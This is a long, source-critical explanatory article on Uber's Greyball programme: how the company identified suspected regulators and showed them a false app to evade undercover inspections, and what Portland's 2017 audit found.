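# Greyball: how Uber identified regulators and showed them a false version of its app

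## Why officials were ordering Uber rides

Greyball was a software tool that Uber, the American ride-hailing company, used to change what chosen people saw in its app. Uber "greyballed" people by tagging their accounts. Their app looked normal but might show ghost cars, icons that represented no real vehicle, and they could not get a ride. The tool was part of a wider programme called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service". According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber created that programme to exclude people it thought were using or targeting its service improperly. From 2014 those people included government officials in several cities and countries, who were ordering rides to build cases against the company. The New York Times exposed the practice in March 2017.

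### What a passenger's phone shows

A passenger who opens the app sees a map with car icons around the phone's position. The phone sends its location to Uber's servers, which return a list of cars and an estimated waiting time. In the mid-2010s, this exchange repeated every five seconds while the app was open, and each reply listed the eight nearest cars. When the passenger requests a ride, Uber offers it to a nearby driver, who uses a separate app. If the driver accepts, the passenger can follow the car on the map as it approaches. Either can still cancel before the pickup.

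The phone displays only what Uber's servers send to the user's account, so two people standing side by side could receive different lists of cars without either noticing. Outsiders had little to check the map against. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson called the company a "black-box" because it published no data on supply or demand.

Passengers could not tell from the app alone whether the cars on its map were real, and in 2015 the map's accuracy was disputed. Vice's *Uber's Phantom Cabs* described a driver, Heather, who opened the passenger app at home and saw four cars beside her pickup point, while the app estimated a 17-minute wait for the closest one. The article, written by two researchers at the think tank Data & Society, also quoted an Uber representative who had told a passenger that the icons were "more of a visual effect" and compared the map to a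 screen saver. Uber vehemently denied showing phantom cars and said it aimed for accuracy, Fortune (2015) reported. The representative may have been wrong, and nothing ties the episode to Greyball.

### UberX and the licensing laws

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 with limousines. In July 2012 it added UberX, a cheaper service using hybrid cars, and in April 2013 it opened UberX to people driving their own cars, often without a commercial licence. This brought Uber into conflict with regulators, because many cities and states require a licence to carry passengers for pay. Portland, Oregon, required permits for drivers and vehicles and a minimum level of insurance. When the city sued in December 2014, its lawyers said that neither Uber nor any of its drivers had applied for the permits, according to CIO's *Uber showdown in Portland escalates as city files suit*. In Pennsylvania, a carrier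 needed a certificate from the state's Public Utility Commission, whose enforcement staff worried that amateur drivers' personal cars might not meet safety standards.

Some officials objected more to Uber's advertising than to the company operating at all. The district attorneys of Los Angeles and San Francisco sued Uber the same week Portland did, arguing that its background checks were ineffective because it did not fingerprint drivers. The Los Angeles district attorney told reporters she did not want to shut the company down, according to the ABA Journal.

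Uber argued that the rules were out of date and that its own safeguards were better. In an appeal to Pittsburgh riders in July 2014, it wrote that it insured every UberX trip in Pennsylvania for up to $1 million, over 28 times what the state required of taxis, and that its drivers passed county, multi-state and federal background checks. Uber also had allies in government, including Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, who publicly sided with the companies against the state commission. Many places later created a legal category for such firms, the transportation network company, and licensed them under it. In 2014 much of that law did not yet exist, and Uber was operating under statutes written for taxis and limousines.

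Uber's policy was to decide when to launch based on what regulators did about unlicensed drivers. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, explained the policy in an April 2013 white paper (Uber, 2013). If a competitor ran a service with unlicensed drivers for 30 days without direct enforcement against them, Uber would treat this as "tacit approval" and launch its own. If there was "clear and consistent enforcement" within the 30 days, Uber would stay out. Under this policy, regulators could keep Uber out of a city by citing drivers. Kalanick also wrote that he thought his rivals Lyft and Sidecar were betting that regulators would mostly be unable to act before the services had won a critical mass of customers.

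In practice, Uber went further than the white paper allowed. It launched in the Pittsburgh area on 11 February 2014 and applied for authority two months later. When judges at the state commission ordered it to stop on 1 July, it announced that it would carry on. The commissioners concluded that Uber had made an "intentional and calculated business decision" to start before it had authority (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, *PUC Upholds $11.4 Million Uber Penalty for 2014*, 2016). Uber also launched in Portland over officials' objections, Lorenzetti wrote in *Uber drives out of Portland (for now)* (2014). There is little sign of tacit approval in either place. Meanwhile, Uber asked its riders to lobby the regulators, and continuing to operate gave it more riders to ask.

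### What an undercover ride could prove

To penalise an unlicensed carrier, an official has to show that a particular driver carried somebody for money. This was difficult with UberX because the vehicles were private cars, which were hard to pick out in traffic, and satisfied passengers had no reason to complain. Officials therefore ordered rides themselves through the app, in undercover inspections that the press often calls stings. An official who took a ride could identify the driver and the car, and could testify to both and to the charge for the trip.

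A few rides could give officials grounds to penalize drivers or Uber itself. In Pittsburgh in early 2014, an undercover police officer ordered rides through the app and cited the drivers who turned up, according to CBS News' *PUC Puts Lyft and Uber In Park*. Pennsylvania state Senator Fontana (2014), probably describing the same operation, wrote instead that an enforcement officer from the Public Utility Commission's investigation bureau was responsible for 32 citations to Lyft and Uber drivers, with proposed fines of $1,000 per day of operation. He presented the order of 1 July as the result of those citations. In Portland, officials completed three rides on a Saturday night in December 2014, and by Monday the city had issued Uber two civil penalties, GeekWire reported.

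After Uber became legal, officials kept ordering rides, but now to check on drivers and vehicles. The Portland Bureau of Transportation calls these checks field audits. An officer poses as a customer, takes a short trip, watches how the driver behaves and drives, then verifies the driver's credentials and checks the vehicle's safety. An operator that recognised the officer could also defeat this kind of inspection, for instance by sending only its best drivers.

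The largest penalty for unlicensed service in these early disputes came from Pennsylvania. Uber's own data showed that it provided 122,998 trips there before it had authority to operate, nearly 42,000 of them after it was ordered to stop. Administrative judges recommended a penalty of $49.9 million. The commissioners cut it to $11,364,736, which also covered Uber's failure to answer requests for evidence. The commission's *PUC Orders $11.4 Million Penalty Against Uber for Operating Without Authority* (2016) says they reduced it because Uber had changed its practices and had shown no significant compliance problems since. Two of the five commissioners dissented over the amount, one citing the minimal harm done. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber called the fine "absurd" and the offences "technical violations", and that the fine was six times larger than any the commission had imposed before.

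The commissioners defended fines per trip as a way to stop companies from treating illegality as a "cost of doing business". That looks optimistic, because Uber appealed and then settled for about $28 per unauthorised trip, which it paid three years late, when it already had a licence (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, *PUC Approves $3.5 Million Settlement with Uber*, 2017).

A successful inspection also had more immediate consequences. A driver facing a $1,000 citation might stop driving, and Portland threatened drivers with fines of up to $5,000 and impoundment of their cars. Uber sometimes covered such costs. In California in 2014, it told drivers to pick up passengers at airports without a permit and promised to pay any citations. But paying fines would not help if Uber had to stop operating in a city altogether. The litigation in Portland took its cars off the road for about four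 months, and it lost the fares they would have earned.

Uber could also stop an inspection before a driver arrived. A taxi firm that wanted to avoid inspectors would have to recognise them at the kerb or by their voices on the phone. Uber received every request from a named account before any driver did, and it controlled what that account saw and whether a car came. If no car came, the official had no driver to cite, only a failed request, and requests often fail for ordinary reasons. Since a single officer could account for dozens of citations, Uber could seriously weaken a city's enforcement by tagging only a handful of accounts.

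Greyball could interfere with regulators gathering first-hand proof to open a case, but altering an inspector's map did not change Uber's trip records. The Pennsylvania commissioners based their penalty on trip records that Uber had to disclose in the proceedings.

### Timeline

- 2014: Uber began the VTOS programme, to which Greyball belonged.
- 5 to 19 December 2014: Uber used Greyball against officials in Portland, where it had just launched without permits. It suspended service there on 21 December.
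- 24 April 2015: Uber returned to Portland with a permit. By its own records, it had removed the tags by that day.
- 3 March 2017: The New York Times published its report on Greyball.
- 8 March 2017: Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, announced that the company would no longer use the tool against officials, Fortune (2017) reported.
- April 2017: Portland's transportation bureau completed its audit. By then a federal prosecutor in California had notified the city that Uber was the subject of an inquiry.
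- September 2017: Portland officials announced that Uber had evaded 16 government officials, and imposed no fine, according to Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017). In the same month Transport for London, which licenses private-hire firms in the British capital, refused to renew Uber's licence and gave Greyball as one of its reasons.
- July 2022: The Guardian began publishing stories from a leak of more than 124,000 Uber documents, some of which concerned Greyball in European countries.
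- March 2024: Uber agreed to pay about $178 million to settle a class action by some 8,000 taxi drivers and others in Australia, one of the countries where it had used Greyball.

### The kinds of evidence

What is known about Greyball outside Uber comes from employees, inspectors and city audits. Employees who worked with the tool can explain its purpose and who knew about it, and internal documents can support their accounts, but each employee saw only part of the operation and newspaper readers cannot question them. An inspector's notes can establish when and where a ride failed, but on their own they cannot show whether Uber had tagged the inspector's account or the driver had changed his mind. City auditors are better able to work out which happened because they can compare many inspections and demand records from the company, but they depend on what the company hands over. They also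 have difficulty showing that something did not happen, as the Portland Bureau of Transportation conceded in its own report.

People whose emails are leaked were writing to colleagues, so they had less reason to embellish. Their emails can show what managers wanted and when, but a request for a tag does not prove that an engineer applied it, and whoever leaked the documents may have chosen which ones to include. In a licensing case, the company has to answer questions with its permission to operate at stake. But those questions concern its fitness to hold a licence, so much of what a historian wants to know may never come up.

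Uber's public statements are most credible when they damage Uber, but its explanations of its motives need support from other sources. Prosecutors can compel documents that reporters and city inspectors cannot obtain, but an inquiry that ends without charges may produce no public findings. A civil complaint contains one side's allegations, and if the parties settle, no court tests them.

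## What employees and internal documents showed in 2017

The public first learned how Greyball worked from four current and former Uber employees, who described the tool to Mike Isaac, a technology reporter at the New York Times, and gave him documents. In *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide*, Isaac (2017) withheld their names because the tool was confidential and they feared retaliation. He did not say what jobs they held or whether they had worked together. He also did not say which of his statements came from the documents and which from the employees' memories, so readers cannot tell how many of the four confirmed any particular detail.

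Fortune (2017) reported that Uber acknowledged Greyball's existence the week the article appeared. Five days after the article's publication, Uber's chief security officer, Sullivan (2017), wrote in *An update on "greyballing"* on the company's website that Uber could "hide the standard city app view for individual riders" and show them a different one. He said Uber would now prohibit employees from using this against regulators. The post is close to an admission, since a company has little reason to ban something it never did. But Sullivan did not explain how Uber had recognised regulators, and the evidence available on that point in 2017 came from the four employees and their documents.

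The first version of The New York Times' *How Uber Used Secret Greyball Tool to Deceive Authorities Worldwide* (2017) included Italy among the countries where Uber had evaded the authorities, and gave the number of people at Uber who knew about the tool as "at least 50 to 60". Soon after publication, the Times removed Italy and changed the number to at least 50. Isaac still listed Boston, Paris, Las Vegas, Australia, China and South Korea as examples, not as a full list. The change to the number may only reflect caution, but removing a country is more substantial and suggests that the evidence was weaker for some places than for others. Isaac described only the Portland operation in any detail.

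### How Uber looked for officials

When Uber moved into a new city, it appointed a general manager whose job included spotting enforcement officers. Isaac wrote in *Super Pumped* (2019), his later book about Uber, that these managers were usually in their twenties and mostly had little professional experience. They therefore needed signs that someone without investigative training could use.

Uber used location as one sign that a user might be a regulator. It drew a geofence, a boundary on a digital map, around government offices and watched for people nearby who kept opening and closing the app, which employees called "eyeballing". The app already sent Uber the location data it needed for this. An inspector might open and close the app to check whether cars were operating, without needing a ride, but a court clerk might do the same while waiting for the fare home to drop.

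Uber also checked whether a user's payment card came from an institution such as a police credit union. A card's number identifies its issuer, so this would have been quick. But it would pick out police officers generally, most of whom have nothing to do with taxi licensing.

Officials who ran large operations sometimes bought dozens of mobile phones and opened a new account on each. According to Isaac, Uber employees responded by going to local electronics stores and looking up the device numbers of the cheapest phones on sale, because cities with small budgets often bought those. Isaac did not specify the kind of number, but it may have been the IMEI, a 15-digit number that every mobile phone carries, whose first eight digits identify the model. With a list of those digits, Uber could have flagged every phone of a cheap model, including those of riders with little money.

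Uber also used device numbers against fraud. In NPR Illinois' interview *The Meteoric Rise And Fall Of Uber's Founder* (2019), Isaac explained that swindlers in China were wiping their iPhones and signing up again to collect money for fake rides. Uber recorded each phone's IMEI so that it could recognise and block the phone after a wipe, a practice that Apple's rules later forbade. This method works only on phones that Uber has already recorded, so it would not have helped against an inspector with a new phone. That may be why employees went to the shops themselves.

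Uber's staff had at least a dozen or so such signals, but Isaac described only a few. If the signals left them unsure, they searched online for the user's social media profiles and other information. In the book, Isaac made the more serious allegation that Uber's security personnel spied on government officials and sometimes followed them home. He did not include this in the 2017 article, and the passage in the book gives no names, places or dates, so it deserves more caution than the rest.

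### Why the signals were not enough

To identify officials, Uber had to pick a tiny group out of all its accounts using a few visible traits. When a group is that small, even a good signal can flag mostly the wrong people, because they far outnumber the right ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Isaac reported no figures that would show how badly it affected Uber, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

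Suppose that 20,000 people in a city open new Uber accounts in the weeks after a launch, and 20 of them are officials. Suppose also that 80% of the officials, but only 2% of the ordinary riders, frequently open and close the app near government offices. If Uber tagged everyone who did this, it would tag 16 officials and about 400 ordinary riders. About 96% of the people tagged would be ordinary riders, even though the behavior is 40 times as common among officials.

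A second signal would help Uber tell officials from ordinary riders. Suppose that half of the officials and 5% of ordinary riders carry a certain cheap phone, and that within each group, owning one is unrelated to eyeballing. If Uber tagged only people who eyeballed and carried the phone, it would tag 8 officials and about 20 riders.

| Accounts (invented numbers) | Officials | Ordinary riders | Officials as a share |
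|---|---|---|---|
| All new accounts | 20 | 19,980 | 0.1% |
| Eyeballing near government offices | 16 | about 400 | 3.8% |
| Eyeballing and a cheap phone | 8 | about 20 | 29% |

Most of the tags would still be wrong, and Uber would now miss 12 of the 20 officials. That is a lot, since a single officer may have been responsible for 32 citations in Pennsylvania.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. The odds that a random new account belongs to an official are 1 to 999. Each independent signal multiplies those odds by the ratio of its frequency among officials to its frequency among riders. Eyeballing, with a ratio of 40, raises the odds to about 1 to 25, and the cheap phone, with a ratio of 10, raises them to about 1 to 2.5. For nine tags in ten to be right, the odds would have to reach 9 to 1, which requires a combined ratio of about 9,000 and could be achieved by adding a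 third independent signal with a ratio of 23.

Uber's dozen signals provided less evidence than a dozen independent signals would have, because real signals overlap. A typist at a police station is likely to open the app near a government office and may well have a police credit union card, both because of her job. Multiplying the two ratios would count that job twice and greatly overstate the chance that she is an inspector.

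How much this mattered to Uber depended on what its mistakes cost. A rider whom Uber tagged by mistake could not get a car and might switch to Lyft. An official whom Uber missed could fine a driver or impound a car, and Isaac reported that Uber put its lost revenue at thousands of dollars for each ticket or impoundment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each missed official costs Uber $3,000 and each lost rider $100. Tagging all 416 people who repeatedly open and close the app near government offices, 16 officials and 400 riders, would save $48,000 and lose $40,000, a net gain of only $8,000. If employees instead spent ten minutes looking up each person, or about 70 hours in total, Uber could tag most of the officials and leave most of the riders alone.

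This fits the procedure that Isaac described, in which employees used the signals to narrow down the possible officials and then searched online when they were unsure. The search would miss an officer who signed up under a false name, because there would be no profile to find. Isaac did not report that Uber calculated scores or measured its errors, and he gave no figures for how many people it tagged or how many of them were ordinary riders.

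The New York Times described tagged users more carefully in later versions of its article. In the first version, it wrote that employees used the signals to judge whether users were "very likely city officials", and described what happened when "a tagged officer" called a car. It later changed "very likely" to "probably" and the officer to "someone tagged this way". The editors may only have been tidying the prose, but the later wording is more accurate because a tag recorded Uber's opinion of who somebody was, which could be wrong.

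### The tag and the altered view

Once employees had decided that a user was connected to law enforcement, they tagged the account with a short piece of code, the word "Greyball" followed by a string of numbers, which Isaac did not explain. In the book, he described the tag as attached to the account and marking the user as a threat to the company. He wrote that police officers, transportation officials and legislative aides might receive one. If so, an inspector could not avoid the tag by logging in on a colleague's phone, but a new account would start without one. That would explain why officials bought phones by the dozen.

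When a tagged person asked for a car, Uber could show a false version of the app full of ghost cars, or it could show that no cars were available. An inspector who saw no cars might conclude that few drivers were working or, as Isaac put it to NPR Illinois, that the service was too busy. Ghost cars would suggest that the service was running normally, and the inspector might spend all evening trying to catch one. Isaac did not report how Uber chose between the two. Showing no cars seems safer for a company that wanted to hide an illegal service, since an inspector who saw ghost cars would at least know that Uber claimed to be operating.

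Uber did not always keep real drivers away from officials. According to Isaac, when Portland's inspectors did hail real drivers, the drivers quickly cancelled. If a driver picked up a tagged person by accident, Uber occasionally phoned the driver with instructions to end the ride. These calls show that Uber was prepared to have its staff intervene when the software failed. Some drivers probably learned from the calls that Uber was avoiding certain passengers, although Isaac did not report what else the callers said.

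He also left it unclear why the other drivers cancelled. Uber may have warned them, or the acceptance and the cancellation may both have been part of the false view. Isaac's book does not resolve this. It describes an evening in December 2014 when Erich England, a Portland inspector, requested a ride from outside a concert hall. A driver five minutes away accepted and then cancelled. The app showed the car driving past, but England never saw it. The car could have been a ghost car, or a real driver could have changed his mind a street away.

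Isaac concluded in the article that greyballing had been effective so far, citing mainly the inspector England's failure to catch an Uber. One inspector's failure on one evening is weak evidence that a worldwide programme was effective. Officials in Portland completed three rides on one night that same month, so the tool did not stop every inspection.

### From protecting drivers to avoiding officials

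The employees said Uber developed these methods partly to protect its drivers. Isaac reported that taxi companies and their workers had attacked new Uber drivers in several countries, including France, India and Kenya. Attackers could use the app to find drivers, since anyone with an account could watch the cars on the map or summon one. Where taxi and limousine firms were working against Uber, it began greyballing to scramble the locations of UberX drivers so that competitors could not find them. Uber told the Times that this was still the tool's main use in 2017.

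As an example of the violence, Isaac cited a 2015 incident in Paris, when the singer Courtney Love tweeted that protesters had ambushed her Uber and were holding her driver hostage. Drivers were evidently in danger, but Uber had already used Greyball against officials in Portland in December 2014, so this incident cannot explain why it built the tool.

As Uber entered new markets, its engineers saw that the methods they used to hide drivers from attackers would also work on law enforcement. They had to change little in the software, because in both cases Uber had to identify an account and send it a false map. But Uber chose the accounts differently. According to employees, the signals included a police credit union card and a habit of opening the app outside a government office. Neither would help identify a violent taxi driver, so if the employees described the signals correctly, someone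 at Uber must have added them to find officials.

In Tampa, Florida, Uber accused the transportation authority of colluding with taxi companies against ride-hailing services. Employees who believed this may have underestimated the difference between hiding drivers from competitors and hiding them from inspectors.

Isaac's account of the origin in the book's prologue makes Uber look more calculating. He wrote that general managers, engineers and security professionals had developed the system together and "perfected" it over months to help the launch team in each city identify would-be regulators, watch them and secretly stop them from getting rides. If that is right, the work must have been under way by the autumn of 2014, since Uber was using the tool in Portland at the start of December. The prologue does not mention the earlier use against competitors, but the two accounts are compatible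 if the team spent those months adapting an existing tool. Employees who had worked on Greyball may have wanted to stress its innocent beginnings, which Isaac may have left for later so that he could open his book with the scandal.

Isaac's book *Super Pumped* (2019) draws on many more people than his Times article. He told Chicago Booth Review's *The Book Report* (2020) that he had talked to probably 150 to 200 people in his years of reporting on Uber, though he did not say how many of them knew about Greyball. The book is not fully independent of the article, since its endnotes cite the article for the claim about eyeballing. The prologue is also imprecise in places. Isaac wrote there that Uber operated "with impunity" in Portland for the next three years, although it did not operate there for about four months of that period.

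The book also says that Uber used Greyball in Philadelphia. Isaac's article of 3 March 2017 had not listed the city, but he connected it with the tool two months later in a Times report on the federal inquiry, which he cites in the book's endnotes. In his endnotes on the UberX launch there, he also refers to documents in his possession. Uber launched UberX in Philadelphia on 17 October 2014 without certification, about seven weeks before the Portland launch. It had a strong incentive to avoid inspectors because the Philadelphia Parking Authority, in *Message to Gegen/Uber Black Drivers*, threatened every UberX car with a $1,000 fine and impoundment. The authority also told licensed drivers that the new service was unfairly taking their work.

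### The playbook and its approval

Isaac reported that after testing Greyball, Uber's engineers wrote a playbook of tactics for using it and distributed it to general managers in more than a dozen countries on five continents. If so, Uber could not plausibly blame the practice on a few overzealous local managers. The playbook does not show that every manager who received it used it, and Isaac did not name the countries. The programme was still running, mostly outside the United States, when his article appeared. Some later evidence supports his account of its scale. Davies and Bhuiyan (2022), in *Uber used Greyball fake app to evade police across Europe, leak reveals*, reported that leaked documents showed Uber using the false app in Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark, none of which Isaac had listed.

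Isaac wrote that Uber's legal team, led by general counsel Salle Yoo, had approved Greyball. Ryan Graves, an early employee who had become senior vice president of global operations and a board member, knew about the programme. Neither Yoo nor Graves responded to Isaac's requests for comment. At least 50 people inside Uber knew about the tool, and some doubted that it was ethical or legal.

These claims are important because they would make Greyball a company policy rather than a secret project of its engineers. But Isaac did not report when the lawyers approved it or what they had been told. According to Sullivan, Uber used the same technology to run marketing promotions, prevent fraud and let employees test new features. A lawyer could have approved any of those uses, or hiding drivers from attackers, without considering that managers might use the tool against inspectors. Some of the 50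 people may also have known Greyball only as a defence against fraud.

The employees' doubts are evidence against such an innocent reading of all of it. Few people would be troubled by a marketing promotion, and Isaac wrote that some of the troubled employees knew how Uber was using the tool. So at least part of the group understood that Uber was deceiving officials. Isaac did not establish how large that part was or whether it included Yoo or Graves.

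Isaac did not report in 2017 whether Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, knew about Greyball. In the book, Isaac wrote that Kalanick "gave the word" for the Portland launch, and that managers in the region understood they were to protect the drivers and trick the cops. The description of what managers understood is Isaac's paraphrase, and he did not quote an order from Kalanick or identify anyone who received one. His account is reasonable evidence that Kalanick ordered the launch, but much weaker evidence that he ordered anyone to tag officials.

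## What inspectors saw and what Portland's audit found

### Cancelled rides in December 2014

Portland's inspectors encountered Greyball more than two years before the public heard of it. On Friday 5 December 2014, the day Uber launched in the city, a regulatory specialist from the Portland Bureau of Transportation went to the Arlene Schnitzer Concert Hall downtown. Between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m., the specialist booked four rides through the app, but the drivers cancelled all four, according to an affidavit that the bureau quoted in its 2017 audit.

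The affidavit is good evidence that the cancellations happened. It is a sworn statement that gives a place and a half-hour window. The specialist also had little reason to invent cancellations, because the city filed the affidavit in court to stop Uber from operating without permits, and the bookings helped its case whether or not a car came. But the cancellations don't prove that Uber had tagged the account, since four wary drivers could have cancelled on their own.

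The Oregonian, Portland's daily newspaper, also filmed Erich England, the inspector in Isaac's account, failing to get a ride. The Oregonian's *Portland, Ore., Officials End Inquiry into Uber's Alleged Regulator-Dodging Software* (2017) later described the video as showing "the software in action", which viewers could not have known in 2014. The bureau did not name the specialist who signed the affidavit, but it may have been England, because Isaac also placed him outside a concert hall that month. If so, the affidavit and the film are evidence from one inspector, not two.

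In its first public account, the city said drivers had accepted and then cancelled two rides that enforcement officials requested on the Friday night, according to the Portland Mercury's *The City of Portland Has Already Sued Uber*. The number may be lower because the city had not yet heard about all four of the specialist's bookings, or because it was describing another officer's attempts.

At the time, there was a simpler explanation than software. A reporter who took an UberX ride that weekend wrote that officers were having little success because drivers could look out of the window and inspect a passenger before letting him in (Digital Trends' *Portland is keeping it weird by keeping Uber out*). An inspector with a newspaper camera pointed at him would have been easy to spot. Drivers had reason to be careful, because a ticket cost at least $2,250 and they also risked losing the car and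 spending a night in jail.

This could explain why a driver came close and then left, but not why one cancelled from several streets away, as the driver in Isaac's account of England's evening apparently did. The affidavit does not record how far away the four drivers were. According to Willamette Week, inspectors could see in 2014 that Uber was evading them but did not know how.

### The city opens an inquiry

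Isaac's article gave the city a reason to re-examine those failed requests, but its politicians disagreed about how hard to press Uber. Nick Fish, a city commissioner, wanted the council to use its subpoena power at once. Willamette Week's *Commissioner Nick Fish Demands Portland City Council Investigate Uber* (2017) also reported his new worry that if Uber could secretly refuse inspectors, it could "redline" riders too, refusing people in poor neighbourhoods and keeping the most lucrative fares.

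Mayor Ted Wheeler and Dan Saltzman, the commissioner in charge of transportation, told the bureau to investigate Uber and Lyft and initially gave it 30 days. "We're not going after them for what happened in 2014," Saltzman told the Associated Press (2017). He wanted to know whether anything similar had happened since, and to make sure it would not happen again.

The bureau's staff focused their audit on the period from 24 April 2015, when Uber received its permit, because the bureau began regular field audits then and the companies began reporting their trips every month. For December 2014, the bureau had only its officers' experience and whatever Uber chose to disclose.

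The city auditor had already warned in 2016 that the bureau had not verified the trip data that companies reported. Transportation officials told the auditor that they trusted the data. The auditor also found that the bureau had "no assurance yet against company-level evasion" of its surprise inspections, according to the Portland City Auditor's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017), published a few days after the Greyball story broke.

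### What Uber admitted

On 15 March 2017, Wheeler and Saltzman sent Uber four questions and eight requests for information. Uber's lawyers replied on 7 April, and the city told them the answer was incomplete. The lawyers sent a second reply on 21 April, a week before the bureau published its report. Most of what is known about Greyball in Portland comes from an admission in that second reply.

Uber had tagged 17 accounts and used Greyball against them from 5 to 19 December 2014. Government officials held 16 of the accounts. Only three of the account holders requested rides in that time, and Uber denied all 29 of their requests. According to company records, Uber had removed all the tags by 24 April 2015.

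The Portland Mercury reported that 26 of the 29 requests came from a single account, which leaves three for the other two accounts combined. If the specialist made all four bookings described in the affidavit from one tagged account, and Uber counted them, they must be among the 26. Uber's own records would then attribute to Greyball the cancellations that the specialist had attributed to drivers. The bureau could have checked this by comparing the request times in Uber's records with the half-hour in the affidavit, but it did not report doing so.

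KGW's *Portland concludes Uber 'Greyball' audit* (2017) reported that Uber's spokesman, Bryce Bennett, stressed that only three people had tried to get a ride. That number understates the operation, because Uber had also tagged the other 14, who had not ordered anything during those two weeks. Uber must have identified them some other way, as the employees who spoke to Isaac had described, and it was ready to refuse them rides if they tried.

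If the figures are right, 16 of the 17 accounts Uber tagged, or 94%, belonged to city inspectors. A few crude signals would be much less accurate in a city full of ordinary riders, which suggests that employees looked people up before tagging them. However, Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017) reported that Uber itself had identified the 16 as inspectors, so the 94% may partly reflect Uber's own assessment of its accuracy. The bureau did not report who held the seventeenth account.

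The figures also do not show how many officials Uber missed. It missed at least one, because officials completed three rides on Saturday 6 December. They may have used accounts that Uber had not yet recognised.

Uber said it had used Greyball until 19 December, but it kept operating until just before midnight on 21 December, and the tags were still in place. Perhaps no tagged official asked for a ride in those last two days, in which case 19 December is only the date of the last refusal. Once Uber stopped operating, the tags had nothing to block until it returned in April.

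The city had no independent count to check Uber's figures against. Uber had little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing episode, so it very probably tagged at least 17 accounts and denied at least 29 requests. Whether it did more is less certain, because an official whom Uber blocked and then left out of its reply would have had only a failed request from more than two years earlier as evidence.

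In a letter of 27 March, Lyft told the city that it had never used software like Greyball, tried to evade Portland officials, or shown riders different versions of its app. It also supplied data on the drivers whom the bureau had audited. The bureau knew of no evidence that contradicted Lyft's denials. Lyft had waited for the city's approval before starting in Portland, so it had no illegal service for inspectors to catch in 2014.

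### Comparing street checks with airport checks

The bureau used its own inspections to check whether Uber had continued using Greyball after April 2015. Since then, it had carried out more than 3,500 field audits of taxis, ride-hailing cars and other vehicles for hire. About 1,460 were of Uber drivers and 850 of Lyft drivers, according to *What We Know About Portland's Investigation Into Uber And Greyball* (Templeton, 2017).

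The bureau carried out these audits in two ways. In most of the city, officers ordered cars through the app, so Uber knew which account they were using before it sent a driver. At Portland's airport, officers walked up to drivers waiting for passengers in a holding lot, so Uber could not choose which drivers they met.

The bureau reasoned that if Uber had been sending only its best drivers to the bureau's officers, drivers ordered through the app would pass more often than drivers at the airport, so it compared how often each group failed and what they failed on. It also asked both companies for the age, gender, length of service and customer rating of the drivers it had audited.

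The audit found no marked difference between street and airport inspections in any of the data it obtained, and concluded that neither company had been sending hand-picked drivers. The bureau had carried out the inspections for other purposes, but the airport checks provided a sample of drivers that no Greyball tag could have influenced.

The comparison was weaker for Uber than for Lyft because Lyft supplied its drivers' ratings, while Uber said it did not keep historical ones. A company that wanted to impress an inspector would probably choose drivers by rating, so the bureau lacked the most useful measure for the company it most suspected. Neither company supplied drivers' genders.

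Most of the failures had little to do with driving. Officers recorded at least one violation in 639 audits of Uber drivers and 381 of Lyft drivers, most commonly missing proof of insurance or a missing business licence (The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball*). Based on Templeton's totals, that is about 44% of Uber audits and 45% of Lyft audits. Uber was therefore not choosing drivers for their paperwork, if it was choosing them to please inspectors at all.

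Drivers at the airport may also differ from drivers elsewhere for innocent reasons. Those who wait in a holding lot for long fares may drive full time and know the rules better. If so, they would normally fail less often, and Uber could have sent better drivers to officers in the city without creating a visible gap between the two groups. The bureau would have needed a third group for comparison, such as drivers it ordered in the city from accounts Uber could not have recognised.

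The number of audits also limits how small an effect the bureau could have noticed. Suppose 1,000 of the Uber audits took place in the city and 460 at the airport (an invented split), and the true failure rate was 44% in both places. The observed rates would still differ by chance. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is the square root of 0.44 × 0.56 × (1/1,000 + 1/460), or about 2.8 percentage points. A gap of less than about 5.5 points, roughly twice the standard error, could easily be due to chance.

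The comparison could have exposed a thorough scheme but not a partial one. If Uber had sent better drivers to every officer who used the app, and those drivers failed 34% of the time, the gap would have been 10 points and hard to miss. If Uber had recognised only a third of those requests, the failure rate in the city would have been about 40.7%. The gap would then have been 3.3 points, which the bureau could not have distinguished from chance.

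The more serious problem is that the comparison could not detect what Uber had done in 2014, when it refused officials rides altogether. An officer who cannot get a car has no driver to audit, so refused requests would not appear among the 3,500 field audits. To look for refusals, the bureau needed a record of how often its officers had ordered a car and failed to get one, compared with ordinary customers at the same times and places. Its report gives no such figures.

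Officers completed 1,460 audits of Uber drivers in two years, which is some evidence against widespread refusals. They could hardly have done so many if Uber had been blocking most officers, even allowing for the audits at the airport. Saltzman told the Mercury that the audits did not seem to show regulators having any trouble inspecting Uber. But an officer whose account failed occasionally might have tried again later or borrowed a colleague's phone, and then recorded only the ride that came.

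About once a week, the bureau also checked the files of a random group of drivers, asking the company for everything it had used to approve them. Some drivers failed because they had less than a year of uninterrupted driving history, but these failures became rarer after July 2016 as the companies learned the rules. These checks tested how carefully Uber screened its drivers and did not involve the app, so they have little bearing on Greyball.

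### Complaints from riders

The bureau next looked for signs that Uber or Lyft had been blocking members of the public. Its staff checked the complaints it had received for large numbers of riders reporting cancelled trips. To test Fish's suspicion about redlining, they also looked for places where people regularly could not get a car, especially neighbourhoods with high crime or a history of poor service. They found no such pattern.

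The complaints were too few to prove much. The bureau had recorded 246 complaints about the entire industry, including taxis, and it expected that industry to provide nearly 7 million rides in 2017 alone. Many complaints also lacked the details staff needed to act on them.

Greyball would also have suppressed the complaints that might have exposed it. A rider who sees no cars on the map will probably assume that drivers are busy, and one who complains will usually write to Uber. Officials who kept trying to get a ride were the most likely to notice something wrong, and Uber had the most reason to tag them.

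The companies' trip reports could in principle have filled the gap, because they covered far more rides than the complaints did and a neighbourhood that Uber refused to serve should show few trips. But Uber and Lyft had compiled the reports themselves, and the auditor had found a year earlier that the bureau was not verifying them.

The bureau conceded that its work could not prove Uber had stopped blocking Portland's inspectors, but the findings indicate that Uber was probably not doing so on a large scale after its service became legal. Uber also had much less reason to block them by then, since an inspector could cite a driver for missing papers but could no longer prove that the whole service was unlawful.

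### What other cities reported

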